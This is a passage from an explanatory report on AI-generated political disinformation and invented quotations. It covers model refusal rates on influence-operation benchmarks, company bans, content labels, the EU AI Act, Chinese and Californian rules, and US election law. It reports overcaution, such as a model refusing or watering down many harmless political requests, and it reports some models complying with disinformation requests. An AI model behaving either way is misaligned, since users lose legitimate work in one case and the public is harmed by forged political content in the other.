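| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 15.8% | 91% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 96% |

The figures in the second column are included in those in the first. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but more than half of its posts softened or omitted the allegation. Claude Haiku's low rate partly reflects a general caution about politics. It often added advice about journalism ethics to posts about harmless facts, and the grading program counted those posts as weakened.

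This caution also affects harmless requests. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 political requests come from influence operations. At the rates in the table, Haiku would decline or water down 91 of those 100, along with 2,970 of the 9,900 harmless requests, or about 33 harmless ones for each harmful one. GPT-5.6 Sol would decline or water down only about 56 of the 100, along with 495 harmless requests, or about nine for each harmful one.

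Refusals can also reflect a government's sensitivities. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts about 96% of the harmless facts but only 18% of a set of well-documented facts critical of China. Newer models aren't always stricter. Claude Opus 4.8 complied about 3% of the time, while its successor, Opus 5, complied 13.2% of the time. All four researchers work for pattrn.ai, whose monitoring system supplied the claims, and they tested only in English.

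Models refuse much less often when a false claim looks innocuous. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a simulation in which one model had to write a post supporting a fabricated claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 times (2.4%), Claude Opus 5 refused three times, and eight other models never did. In *InfoOps Bench*, Sonnet 5 complied only 10% of the time. Part of the gap exists because the simulation recorded only outright refusals. The false claims also differed. Some in the simulation were about nonexistent things that a model might later recommend to a user, and these look less harmful than a political accusation.

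Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports much better results from the company's own tests, which used 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, the rates were 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet. Anthropic chose the requests and graded the answers itself. Its harmful requests may also have been easier to recognise than those in *InfoOps Bench*, which gave no sign of their purpose.

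NewsGuard tested voice assistants on 20 false claims, asking about each in three ways, one of them a request for a script presenting the claim as true. Gemini repeated the false claim in 14 of 60 answers (23%) and ChatGPT in 13 (22%). These totals combine all three kinds of prompt, so the rate for scripts alone could have been as high as 14 out of 20 for Gemini.

None of these tests asked for a statement in a named politician's voice, so there is no current refusal rate for invented statements. Indirect evidence suggests that refusals are uncommon. GPT-4 Turbo produced all 520 imitations for the *Question Time* experiment, and Alsadhan got thousands of tweets in the styles of Trump and Obama. Both were legitimate research projects, but a model could not have distinguished their requests from a forger's.

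### What a company can see in an account

An account's history reveals more than any single request. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to flag possible violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review.

Investigators look for links between accounts, as the Rybar case illustrates. One user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on X, each under a different account. Any one of the posts could have been an ordinary person's opinion, but it was much harder to explain innocently why six supposedly unrelated accounts had posted the same user's drafts.

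Companies sometimes ban people who are open about what they are doing. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating presidential candidate Dean Phillips on behalf of a group that supported him. This was reportedly OpenAI's first action against political misuse (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*).

A case that OpenAI published in February 2026 shows that a refusal alone may achieve little. In mid-October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents, and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused to help.

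At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtags listed in the report and found matching posts and memes on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. None appeared to have been made with OpenAI's models. OpenAI banned the account.

The campaign had little visible effect. The most popular meme that the investigators found on Pixiv had 108 views, and no YouTube video had more than four. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The refusal doesn't explain the small audience, since the operator found another way to plan and write. The platforms' removals may have done more to limit it. OpenAI cautions that it probably saw only part of the campaign. It also has an interest in showing that its safeguards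 work.

The user also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operation's own machines. A ban affects none of these. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, but the people who promoted the International Burke Institute got access through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. When OpenAI banned them in August 2026, the institute's website lost a source of promotional posts but none of its articles, which ChatGPT hadn't written. Of 36 articles sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere.

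Still, the bans in both cases exposed a good deal of activity that didn't involve ChatGPT. Such bans work only while operators keep using models that a company can monitor. They also require the company to examine what customers write, and an innocent customer may lose an account, though OpenAI allows appeals. They don't stop a Dunmere councillor who asks for one callous sentence and never returns, because a single request doesn't give the company a pattern to detect.

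### Labels on social networks

Platforms have designed their labels mainly for pictures and video. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, traces Meta's labelling of AI content to February 2024 and attributes it to the growing realism of AI-generated media. Meta's newer detection tool checks images. OpenAI's election measures also focus mostly on images. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) describes image watermarks, a public tool for checking images, and a rule that turns requests for pictures of election interference into cartoons. Readers can see that a cartoon isn't a photograph, but they can't tell whether a typed quotation is real from how it looks.

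Labels can also lower belief in true information. Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, 2024). An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. A "false" label had about three times the effect. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that a machine had written the whole headline without supervision, not that the headline was false. A label that explained what the human did might therefore lower belief in true stories less.

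In another experiment, reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Telling readers that an AI had written them did not significantly change this, although nearly all of those given a label believed it. Readers may discount a bare headline because of who wrote it, but judge an argument by its reasons. An invented statement is more like a headline, because readers can only consider whether the person said it.

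Labelling some items may also make unlabelled ones seem more credible. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines in an experiment with 5,271 people. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. But people who saw warnings on some headlines rated the unmarked ones as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because a missing mark no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. These warnings were about truth, so the result may not fully apply to AI labels.

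Readers can reasonably trust unlabelled items more if the labels catch most fakes. If 40 of 100 quotations in a feed are invented and the platform labels 30 of those and no real ones, only 10 of the 70 unlabelled quotations are fake. The chance that an unlabelled quotation is real is then 86%, up from 60% without labels. If the platform labels only four of the fakes, 36 of the remaining 96 quotations are fake, and the chance rises only to 62.5%. Readers who can't see how many fakes a platform misses may trust its unlabelled posts too much. Even a perfect AI label wouldn't show whether the named person had said the words.

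### Removal and reduced distribution

Removing a post stops people from sharing that copy, but screenshots survive, and if the remark was genuine, the platform has censored a politician. A less drastic option is to leave the post up but recommend it to fewer people, which limits a fake's reach and does less harm if the platform is wrong. It also makes it harder to find readers, which known operations have struggled with more than producing text.

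OpenAI has suggested that platforms could use provenance markers when choosing which civic content to recommend. That could work for images, but short quotations seldom carry a usable mark. For text, account behaviour is better evidence, such as dozens of new accounts posting the same hashtag on the same day. Platforms can use this evidence without deciding whether a quotation is real, but it wouldn't catch a single resident of Dunmere posting one fake under his own name.

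### The EU's rules for AI text

The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers text. Article 50 requires a company that provides a text generator to mark the output in a machine-readable form. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it.

The disclosure duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as did the marking duty for systems launched from that date. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, states that this delay did not apply to the other transparency duties. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus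 on AI*, though the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible.

The rules make a large exception for publishers, who need no label if somebody has taken editorial responsibility for the text and it has gone through either human review or editorial control. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines on these rules on 20 July, but left formal adoption until translations were ready. The guidelines define public interest broadly, to include politics, public administration and public health. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that the human review has to be substantive, and that a publisher loses the exception if AI materially changes the text after an editor has approved it. Routine editing is also exempt, and European Commission officials give correcting spelling and grammar as an example.

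If Dunmere were in the EU, the *Courier* could have a model draft its report on the pool closure, have an editor check it properly, and print it without a label. A site like DC Weekly that automatically published rewritten news would have to label it. Because the exception depends on who took responsibility for a text and not on whether it is true, an editor who carefully reviewed the false bacteria story and published it anyway would have no duty under Article 50 to mention AI, though other laws might apply.

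The remark about the sea could fall outside the disclosure duty for other reasons. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video, so an invented written statement counts only as text. The duty also doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a resident who posted the remark as a private joke, or claimed to have done so, might not have to disclose anything. And if someone wrote the remark without AI, the Act wouldn't apply.

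A code of practice fills in the details. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes it as voluntary, but companies that sign it accept some binding commitments. PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code* explains that "will" marks a measure that authorities will monitor, while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) notes that, if the Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate, signatories could use it to show compliance with the law. The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, had signed by the end of July.

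The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The rules also apply to American companies whose output reaches users in the EU. The threat of a fine gives large AI companies a strong reason to comply, as the spread of text watermarks in 2026 shows, but it gives CopyCop's operators almost no reason to do so.

### China and California

China's rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, took effect on 1 September 2025 and are broader than Europe's. Generated text that could confuse or mislead the public needs a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. AI services must also put a hidden label identifying themselves in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. Platforms have to look for these labels and add their own notices. If a platform finds no label but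 detects signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content.

Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. Unlike Article 50, these rules have no general exception for text that an editor has approved. A service may supply text without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. Authorities could use these records to trace a dissident as easily as a forger. The duty to mark suspected AI content also means that errors by machine-text detectors will lead to wrong labels, including on human writing.

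California's AI Transparency Act requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting them. The act doesn't cover text, so a Los Angeles resident could use the tool to check a suspect picture of the mayor but not a suspect quotation. In October 2025, California delayed the start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms that begin in 2027.

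### US election-deepfake laws and the courts

More than two dozen US states had passed laws on AI-generated election content by the end of 2025. Some ban deceptive material close to an election, and others require a label. Most apply to images, audio and video. Texas's 2019 law covers only video, and Minnesota's definition of a deepfake lists recordings, images and photographs. Florida's labelling law extends to "other digital content" in political advertising, but only if it appears to depict a real person doing something that never happened. Most of these laws would not cover a text post with an invented quote from Pellow, even if it imitated his style perfectly.

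Federal proposals have a similar gap. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a Senate bill that would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. The bill's definition of that content covers images, audio and video but not text.

The main court defeats came in California. In 2024 the state passed one law against distributing deceptive audio and visual material about candidates in the months around an election, and another that required large platforms to block or label such material. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee challenged both laws. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez struck down the distribution law because it violated the First Amendment, the US Constitution's protection of free speech. He had earlier called most of it "a hammer instead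 of a scalpel". Satirists could avoid liability only by adding a disclaimer, and on Kohls's video the required lettering would have filled the screen. Mendez struck down the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

In 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block Minnesota's law in the first challenge to it. The court reasoned that Kohls's labelled parodies fell outside the law and that a state legislator who had joined his suit had waited too long to seek an urgent order. It did not rule on whether the law was constitutional, and X had already filed a separate challenge.

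Some older laws do cover written words. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a deliberately altered quotation can be defamatory if the change materially affects its meaning. Public officials must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Someone who invented a quotation would find it hard to deny knowing it was false. Federal election law also bars candidates and their agents from fraudulently speaking in an opponent's name, and in 2024 the Federal Election Commission confirmed that this applies whatever technology they use. But a defamation case can take years, and the election rule doesn't cover a troll with no connection to a candidate.

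### The free-speech dispute

Opponents of these laws argue that governments shouldn't police falsehood in politics, because the officials who decide what is false may have an interest in the answer. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The leading opinion rejected the idea that statements lose constitutional protection simply because they are false, and preferred that others reply with the truth. Another objection is that compulsory labels often spoil jokes by announcing them in advance. People who are unsure what a law prohibits may also avoid saying things it allows.

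Supporters reply that forging a statement differs from lying about policy. A court can decide whether Pellow told people to swim in the sea without deciding whether closing the pool was wise. The law already punishes related deceptions, such as fraud and posing as a government official, and the leading opinion in *Alvarez* left those laws in place. A truthful reply may also come too late to affect an election, and voters have reason to doubt a politician's denial.

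The distinction between false content and false attribution is useful, and a law limited to knowingly passing off invented words as real would be easier to defend than California's. It would also work for text, because it doesn't depend on whether AI was involved. Satire remains difficult. When somebody reposted the satirical Stallone remarks as Denzel Washington's, such a law could have punished whoever knowingly removed the disclaimer and spared the satirist. But prosecutors would have to prove what that person knew, and most people who shared the post probably believed it.

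### Operators beyond the reach of the law

Even a perfectly drafted law is hard to enforce against someone the courts can't reach. Pellow could sue a local rival who invented the remark about the sea, and a court could order the rival to disclose messages and pay damages. But John Mark Dougan lives in Russia, where an American or French judgment is hard to enforce. Sanctions like those the US Treasury imposed on the Moscow think tank can freeze assets and deter business partners, but Storm-1516 kept producing fakes.

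Governments can act more easily against the people and companies at home that a foreign operation relies on than against the operation itself. The American who took $100 to post a false video about Haitian voters was within reach of American courts, as are companies that host counterfeit sites or sell their web addresses. Payments to influencers and news sites leave records that investigators can follow without showing that a language model wrote anything. It is harder to prove that someone who took the money knew the story was false.
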